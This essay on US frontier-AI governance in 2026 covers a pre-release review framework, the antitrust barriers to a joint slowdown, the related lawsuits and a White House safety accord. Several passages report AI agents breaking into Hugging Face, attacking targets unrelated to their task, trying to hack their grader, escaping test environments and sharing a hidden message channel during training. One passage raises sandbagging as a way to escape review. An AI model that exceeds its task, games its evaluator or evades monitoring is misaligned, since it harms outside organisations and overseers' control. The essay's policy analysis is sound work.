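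Officials may still have good reasons to help choose the users. They may know which utilities or banks are most exposed to attack, or which applicants have links to a foreign intelligence service, while a developer may prefer the customers who will pay most. But officials who control access can reward political allies, and outsiders can't easily check whether they have if the criteria are secret.

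### The August framework

The administration met the order's 1 August deadline for a review framework, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had reportedly sent an earlier draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three rivals sent back joint edits, according to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider.

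Semafor reported on 4 August that these companies had not yet seen details of the framework. They may have edited a draft but not seen the final text, in which case nobody outside the government would know how many of their edits were kept.

Later that day, officials went through the framework with more than ten companies, including those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described its main terms, based on people briefed on the meetings:

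- It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly.
- It leaves out open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- Models under review stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Employees have limited access to a model during the 30-day review.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.

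Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Late testing shows more accurately what the public will get, since a model can change a lot during its final training. But it leaves less time to fix a serious fault without postponing the launch.

Testing dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm, so there were good reasons to keep models secure during testing. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while testing the cyber capabilities of Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its testers had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

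Nolan thought the limit on employees seemed to apply to a developer's own staff. If so, the framework would partly close a gap in many earlier proposals, which regulate public releases but let companies use unreleased models internally. It would also be a much heavier burden for a company that uses its newest model to write code and build the next one.

It isn't clear which companies have joined. Nolan wrote that those at the meeting agreed to the framework, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House announced no agreements. Yicai reported that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a company can tell officials it intends to cooperate without signing anything.

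The White House gave details of the voluntary review only to companies it had invited. Semafor reported that firms that weren't briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants stronger rules, but it also objected to the secrecy.

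There is good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape review. But this doesn't explain why the public can't know how long a review lasts, who conducts it or what a company may refuse. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to release key documents, despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them.

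CAISI has not filled the gap. In the spring, the administration pushed out its director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. This makes it harder to trust that a test result won't depend on how the White House feels about the developer.

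### The stalled plan for an industry regulator

A separate draft order would have created a self-regulatory body for the AI industry. The closest American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

Google has supported a similar idea. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, proposed an independent body, backed by the industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Such a body could pay specialists more than the government can. But the companies it judged would also be funding it, which is an obvious weakness.

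The draft order stalled, and any version of it would have lacked what makes FINRA powerful, a federal law that requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. A president can't impose the same duty on AI developers by executive order, so the developers most in need of inspection could have stayed out.

The companies also disagreed about policy. According to Yicai, OpenAI wanted Congress to set a national standard, while Anthropic wanted mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early restrictions on open models. Given these disagreements, a regulator designed to require the companies' consent would probably have had trouble agreeing on its first rules.

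### What a delay costs when rivals don't wait

A delay costs a developer most when a rival is close behind. Suppose a new model will earn its developer an extra $1 billion for each month that it is the best available. If only this developer submits to a review, it loses part or all of its lead:

| Length of review | Rival four months behind | Rival one month behind |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Loses about $0.5 billion of $4 billion | Loses about half of $1 billion |
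| 30 days | Loses $1 billion of $4 billion | Loses the whole $1 billion |
| 90 days | Loses $3 billion of $4 billion | Loses the whole $1 billion, and the rival leads for two months |

If government testing delays a rival's model by just as long, the first developer keeps its full lead. Its revenue comes later, but it doesn't lose customers to a competitor that skipped the review. Companies may therefore fight hard over a 30- or 90-day delay in a voluntary system but care much less about the same delay in a binding one.

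The August framework does not guarantee equal delays, because a developer can decline to take part and a company that releases an open model is exempt. Delays also depend on the meaning of "state of the art". A company that catches up with the leader also goes through a review if the phrase means roughly as good as the best model available, but not if it means better than anything already released.

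The events of June are the closest thing to a real test. Anthropic's two newest models were unavailable for general use for at least 18 days, while its rivals kept selling theirs. Anthropic's sales still grew over the following months. Nobody knows how much more they would have grown without the short interruption, but it clearly didn't ruin the company.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would voluntarily delay its latest frontier model by six weeks, 12 days longer than the government's maximum wait, to strengthen safeguards against hacking. Amodei said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic leads its market, though, and a developer that was losing customers would find the same delay much harder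 to accept.

Companies can also reduce the delay by planning for it. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. If the government's tests run alongside work the company would have done anyway, the extra delay could be much shorter than a month, although the request for nearly finished models makes this harder.

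### Whether early access favours incumbents

Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. A hospital that can't judge a model's security might reasonably treat a federal review as an endorsement. Developers of open models have a particular reason to worry, since even they were unsure whether they could submit their models for review, Nolan found.

The largest companies also had the best chance to influence the rules. Three of them reportedly edited a draft that most of the industry had never seen. If the government asks one of these companies to change a model, the company's staff may already know the officials and the tests. A newcomer would have to get to know both while its release was delayed.

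Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework, according to Axios. They would avoid its paperwork and delays, so the framework is a poor way for the leaders to raise their rivals' costs. The exemption for open models also helps challengers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers that worry Washington most. This exemption is the framework's oddest feature from a security point of view, because review before release matters more for open models. Unlike closed ones, they can't be withdrawn if they prove dangerous after people have downloaded them. Officials told the industry on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

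Early access also affects competition among the organisations that use AI. A bank that gets Mythos 5 months before its competitors can find and fix its software flaws sooner. The June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help, and they could benefit most because they can't afford large security teams. But without a public list of trusted partners, the public can't tell whether these organisations are getting access or whether most of it goes to large companies with good connections in Washington.

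## Calls for a joint slowdown and the antitrust problem

A government review can delay a model for weeks, but it doesn't limit how fast the developer builds the next one. In September 2026, the heads of several rival companies said publicly that AI development was moving too fast. American antitrust law makes it risky for them to act together to slow it down.

### The incidents behind the calls

Anthropic raised the idea of a joint slowdown in June, when Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, according to Semafor. Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

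In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the break-in.

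Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Anthropic and others had similar but milder incidents, and in the same month the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in tests with some safeguards off. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) mentions agents hacking government websites as well as companies. These cases show that agents can go far beyond their instructions, but to know how often they do, we would also need the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

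Staff at the companies reacted before most of their bosses. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

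### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published his own call on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The July incident alone isn't enough to confirm his forecast.

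He wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. They would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough to learn from.

The plan has three steps:

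1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators about the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
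3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei did not want to give up either commercial advantage or the US lead over China. Anthropic therefore offered more scrutiny unilaterally, but shared limits on the pace of AI development depended on its rivals and the federal government.

### Who agreed and who didn't

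Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him within a day. Altman said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had called for mandatory national safety requirements a few days earlier.

Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Over the summer he had suggested giving rivals a week or two to test each other's new models, since they understand the technology and have a reason to hold each other accountable. But they also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, as Amazon was suspected of doing when it took Fable 5's flaws to the White House.

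Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the details needed work but "the direction is correct". He had already proposed a standards body, based on the brokers' self-regulator FINRA, that would test AI models for national security risks. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, liked the idea of embedded evaluators but didn't want "a handful of entities" to control the process.

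Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each company can already move at the pace safety requires, and has good reason to, because it faces "significant liability" if its models cause harm. But no company could pay the damages from a large enough disaster. Jensen Huang thought that market forces were sufficient and that "we don't need any new laws".

The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the risks. On 29 September, before a White House lunch with the executives, he promised to "never stifle" the technology. The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, but Trump wanted little cooperation beyond that, saying "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (Rugaber, Weissert and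 Kinnard, 2026) also quoted him praising the companies' "self-policing". In the 2013 race model, a comfortable lead allows a team to be careful, so Trump's claim that the United States is leading could equally support Amodei's call for a slowdown.

His officials were openly suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

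### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the **rule of reason**, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal **per se** and don't consider the companies' justifications for them.

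A pact to delay better models looks a lot like a limit on output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* how the antitrust risk depends on the pact's design. He uses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until someone fixes the problem.

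If each company decides for itself whether to pause, Section 1 of the Sherman Act hardly matters, because there is no agreement. OpenAI's pauses this year were decisions of this kind. Companies could instead each sign a separate contract with a shared auditor whose tests trigger the pauses. That is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still takes another company's product off the market. A formal agreement among the companies carries the greatest risk, since a court could rule it illegal without considering the danger it was meant to prevent.

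In the theory of the AI race, a shared minimum safety standard can leave every company better off, but only if each can see that the others are keeping to it. Notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating would provide that assurance, but they would also be strong evidence of an illegal agreement.

The companies could lose even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mostly on people outside any transaction, but a company's lawyers would have to advise it to rely on that possibility.

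The bet could be expensive, because successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year. Their losses would total $240 million, so the damages would be $720 million, and each company in the agreement could be liable for the full amount.

### What they may do together

Much safety work doesn't need an antitrust exemption. Companies can publish research, run joint research projects and develop common tests through a standards organisation. A 1984 statute requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and protects ventures that register from triple damages. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also sees more room for joint safety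 work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Rivals generally face fairly little antitrust risk if they share knowledge about making models safer, but much more if they agree on when a model can be released. For example, two companies could agree on how to measure hacking ability, but promising each other not to release any model that scores above 80 would be much riskier.

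A lawsuit is already testing where that line falls. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google in *Buist v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products, harming paying customers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the complaint, which contains no leaked emails, as claiming that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

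The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer. He had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for a waiver. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

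Lehane's remark is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, since it describes contact between rivals and not just similar opinions. But the work he mentioned may have been lawful. The plaintiffs must show that the rivals agreed on pace and that the agreement made products worse or later than they would have been. OpenAI announced a large set of new products eleven days after the plaintiffs sued.

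### Four possible remedies

| Remedy | Who can provide it | What it does for the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | States whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan |
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Explain how the agencies will judge safety cooperation in general |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Can protect the conduct it covers from private lawsuits too |
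| Mandatory standard | Congress, or an agency it has authorised | Replaces an agreement among rivals with a legal duty |

A business review letter is the quickest of these. The companies would describe their plan, including what would trigger and end a pause, and the department would respond. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. During the pandemic in 2020, the agencies aimed to answer urgent public health requests within seven days. A letter would not stop consumers or state attorneys general from suing, so it would not have prevented *Buist*.

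Guidelines have the same limit but would help more companies. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for public comments on the subject in February 2026. A comment from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, favours judging a collaboration by whether it is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Plenty of joint safety research would pass that test, but a slowdown would have trouble doing so.

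Only Congress can give the companies an exemption. Senators sought a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but it apparently did not survive the negotiations. The companies have since approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A broad exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver Amodei described.

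The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from antitrust experts across the political spectrum. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly.

Direct regulation would also be the cleanest legal solution. If a statute required every developer to stop at a given danger level, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, which Felstead notes is plainly not a conspiracy. An informal request from the White House would protect companies much less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Washington's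 habit of setting AI policy through private understandings is therefore particularly unsuited to a slowdown.

Amodei has moved in this direction too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of AI development to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier work more generally. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

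### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) treats the request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares. Whether a slowdown would help Anthropic depends on how the slowdown works.

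Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some measure of capability, a rival's scores 80, and both improve by 10 points a month. The rival is two months behind. If a rule limits everyone to 5 points a month, the rival needs four months to reach the leader's present score, so the leader's head start doubles. Both companies earn money from new capabilities later, but the rival has a harder time overtaking the leader.

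Suppose instead that the rule bars any model above 110 until its developer has solved a particular safety problem. The leader reaches 110 after one month and has to wait. If the problem is still unsolved when the rival reaches 110 two months later, the leader has lost its lead, so this kind of ceiling hurts the leader most.

Amodei's call for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" sounds more like the first rule, which would suit Anthropic. His demand that companies take adequate time to make a model safe could work more like the second. Officials who worry about companies using limits to protect themselves from competitors should therefore examine what triggers the limits and who sets them.

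The pattern of support fits the theory only partly. Anthropic's lead gives it a motive, but OpenAI was falling behind and had an interest in catching up quickly. Still, OpenAI might also gain from a rule that held back companies further behind, and it needed to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face incident. Musk's company was also behind. Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' statement, but its chief executive opposed a coordinated slowdown. Among the opponents, Huang sells chips to companies that are racing each other, and would probably sell fewer if they trained new models more slowly.

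A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than essays. Anthropic accepted evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and on 30 November it delayed its latest model by six weeks. Neither step gives it an advantage over OpenAI unless customers reward it for caution. But even a sincere leading company could write a rule that happens to protect its position, and customers would still get later or weaker products because of reduced competition. The case for having the government set the standard therefore doesn't depend on Amodei's motives.

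### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November four nonprofits went to San Francisco Superior Court: Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. The consumers in *Buist*, by contrast, are suing because AI companies allegedly agreed to slow down.

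The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, including recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. As in *Buist*, the companies' public statements are being used as evidence against them: the nonprofits quote executives' warnings that such systems could cause a catastrophe.

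The nonprofits face serious obstacles. To sue under this law, they must have lost money or property. They may be helped by a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling that an organisation can meet this test by diverting resources to fight the practice it is suing over. They must also persuade a state judge to halt a national industry over harms that mostly haven't happened yet, when neither Congress nor California has banned the work.

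As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the claims.

If the nonprofits won, the court's order would largely solve the companies' antitrust problem, because they would be slowing down to comply with it rather than by agreement with each other. The order would not bind Chinese developers or any American company outside the case. A settlement would be harder to defend, because five competitors that jointly promised to slow down to end a lawsuit might have made the kind of agreement that Section 1 forbids.

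## The September 2026 White House accord

The rivals could not safely agree to slow down, but six of them agreed to something much milder. On 29 September 2026, they and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each company promises to monitor its own frontier models and hire outsiders to check the monitoring. One of the six companies wrote the first draft. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term.

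### From a state dinner to a signed text

Trump hosted a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, on Thursday 24 September. Most of the industry's leaders came, and Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang sat at Trump's table, according to The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who largely controls which bills the House votes on. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the accord to their conversation.

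*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, combining reporting from Semafor and Politico. Zuckerberg talked to Huang about principles for the executives to take to their next meeting with Trump. He then sent round a draft, and Huang helped win over the other guests before their lunch at the White House on 29 September. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. The executives agreed to it at the lunch, and Trump posted it online that evening, five days after the state dinner.

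All of this comes from unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. Semafor had three sources and Politico had five, and both identified Zuckerberg as the main author, so that claim is fairly solid. It is much less clear which words came from Huang or from officials, or what Johnson said to Zuckerberg at dinner.

The accord's text also points to Zuckerberg's influence. Earlier in September he had rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that each company can already move at the pace safety requires. The accord starts from the same idea, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It leaves out much of what Anthropic's Dario Amodei had wanted, including limits on speed and details of how much access the outside auditors get.

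Amodei had a chance to argue his case at a private dinner with Trump on Sunday 27 September, their first one-on-one meeting, according to *White House to convene Trump, Johnson and AI leaders Tuesday* (2026). Nobody has reported any change to the draft as a result. Amodei signed anyway. Anthropic had already committed itself to more than the accord calls for, so signing added little to its obligations, while refusing would have left the company that talks most about safety outside the industry's only joint safety pledge.

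Trump also needed something to show voters, with the midterm elections five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reported that he took questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour, with Johnson and the executives around him. He called the accord "almost like a constitution".

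### The four layers

The accord fits on one page, with a second page for the signatures. It also has a plainer title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduced most of the wording. A company that trains and deploys frontier models promises four layers of checks:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
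2. **An internal checking team.** Staff with enough authority make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers. They too must ensure that the company fixes what the checkers find.

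The passage on hacking responded to the summer's incidents. The best known was OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Meta had also disclosed an incident.

If an AI agent on a hacking test starts to probe a real company's servers, the internal controls should detect the connection and cut it off. The checking team should already have tested whether similar escapes set off the alarm. If the alarm failed when the outside auditor tried it, the auditor would tell the board committee, even if the managers responsible preferred to keep quiet.

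That last link matters because warnings don't always reach people who will act on them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had disregarded internal concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. A board committee with its own line to the auditors is a sensible answer to this kind of failure, but it would not help if the directors also wanted to ship the product quickly.

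The accord's design closely resembles US regulation of company accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's managers assess their own financial controls, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of independent directors oversees that firm. The act also created a public body to inspect auditors, barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and set prison terms for executives who knowingly certify false reports. The accord adopts a similar structure within companies but includes no comparable federal oversight, restrictions or penalties.

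A bigger weakness is the phrase "operating as intended". An auditor can confirm that a control works as the company designed it even if the design is poor. If a developer sets its alarm to go off only after an agent has attacked 100 outside systems, and it reliably does, the control is operating as intended. To judge whether 100 is acceptable, the auditor would need an outside standard, which the accord doesn't supply. The accord also doesn't name a level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model.

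The companies agree to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They also write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the document doesn't commit any company to support a statute. They say they will take the steps whether or not a law requires them. Trump signed the document as president, but it contains no government commitments.

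### Who signed and who didn't

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI (now SpaceX's AI division) and Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Sam Altman was giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Their lines of business are a possible but weak explanation. Both companies make most of their AI money by renting out computing power and reselling other companies' models, but Nvidia mainly designs chips, and its chief executive helped promote the accord. Microsoft also doesn't seem to object to voluntary arrangements in general, since it agreed in May to let CAISI examine its models.

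Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so the accord would not commit either company to monitor a frontier model it trained itself or to hire an auditor. The accord does cover the OpenAI and Anthropic models they resell, because those developers signed.

### How it compares with the 2023 commitments

The Biden White House also relied on promises, and many of the same companies made them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the first group in July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round that September, which included Nvidia. Of the accord's six signers, only Musk's company is new to White House pledges of this kind. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

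| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Security tests before release, partly by independent experts | Monitoring during training and deployment, with an outside auditor to check it |
| Sharing information | With other companies, governments, civil society and academics | Regular meetings among the companies |
| Model weights | Investment in protecting unreleased weights | No specific promise |
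| Flaws found by outsiders | Help for people who find and report them | Nothing |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks or other labels | Nothing |
| Public reporting | What systems can do, where they fail and which uses suit them | Nothing; reports go to the board committee |
| Societal risks such as bias | Priority for research | Nothing |
| Great social problems | AI that helps to solve them | Nothing |
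| Models that hack on their own | Only general tests for cyber risks | A promise to prevent it |
| Internal checking team | Nothing | Required of each signer |
| Board oversight | Nothing | A committee of independent directors |

The accord covers fewer subjects than the 2023 commitments but is more detailed about who inside a company is responsible for safety. The 2023 commitments didn't assign anyone to check that a company kept them. The accord gives that job to three separate groups, although the company pays all of them.

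The accord's attention to training is also an improvement. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its models. But the 2023 commitments called for independent experts to test the models themselves before release. The accord's auditor assesses the company's controls instead, and nothing requires that assessment to happen before a launch.

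The public loses most in the comparison. The accord contains no commitment to publish anything, and it doesn't mention sharing information with governments or researchers. Some signers publish a lot about their models anyway, but the accord gives reluctant companies no reason to start.

The two presidents also had different plans for legislation. Biden's officials wanted to follow the commitments with a law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap and reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation on the subject. Speaker Johnson, whose dinner conversation led to the pledge, explained why the House had no legislation ready. He told reporters that fast technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI and that consensus was "elusive". Voluntary pledges can also reduce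 the pressure for a law.

### The task force

After the lunch, Trump told reporters he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety and would soon name a new official to lead AI policy. The body that emerged is a White House task force that the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had formally adopted a charter by 15 October.

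Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows the system of company audits that the accord resembles. There are three vice chairs:

- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the assessment that called Anthropic a supply-chain risk;
- Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC);
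- Scott Kupor, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who became head of the government's personnel office in 2025.

Anthropic therefore has to discuss its safety controls with an official whose department is still fighting it in court. Ferguson's role is also unusual, because his agency enforces antitrust law and he has doubted the companies' motives for seeking an exemption. His presence may reassure the companies that they can discuss auditing standards, but it doesn't protect them if they discuss release dates, because an official's approval is no defence to an antitrust claim.

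Only a statute, not the charter, could give the task force power to fine a developer or inspect its models without its consent. The task force's influence comes from its members' other jobs, which together give them a say in defence contracts, intelligence work and FTC investigations. A company might well worry about offending them, but the members could use that influence to reward loyalty as easily as to improve safety.

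### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates when the companies signed it. Nine weeks later, on 3 December, the task force met representatives of all six and agreed on some. The White House published them on social media that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has undertaken to do:

| What each company will do | By |
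|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make it easier to see whether a company is keeping its promise. In January, journalists can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company that has none will be embarrassed. But most of the commitments are to set things up. A company can meet the commitment to hire an auditor by signing a contract on 31 December, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. The companies only aim to hold the board committee's meeting and have not committed to it.

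The dates are also in an awkward order, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. The auditors can use January to learn how the company works, so the gap needn't waste their time. But a company could choose its auditor first and then write the standards with that auditor's preferences in mind. The word "internal" also leaves it unclear whether all six companies will have the same minimum or each will write its own.

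Four other questions are still open.

The accord calls for an "independent" auditor or evaluator but doesn't define independence. A company could hire a small research group that knows how to test models, or a large accounting firm that knows how to test controls but also sells the company other services. Few organisations can do both kinds of testing well. If auditors have to compete for six very rich clients, strict auditors may lose business to lenient ones, which would put pressure on auditors to lower their standards.

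An auditor who only reads policies and interviews managers would probably have missed what amounted to a message board among OpenAI's models. Finding something like that requires access to training records and internal versions of models. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised such access to embedded evaluators, but the accord doesn't require the other companies to provide it.

The companies must announce their plans for technical safeguards, but they don't have to publish an auditor's findings or even give them to the task force.

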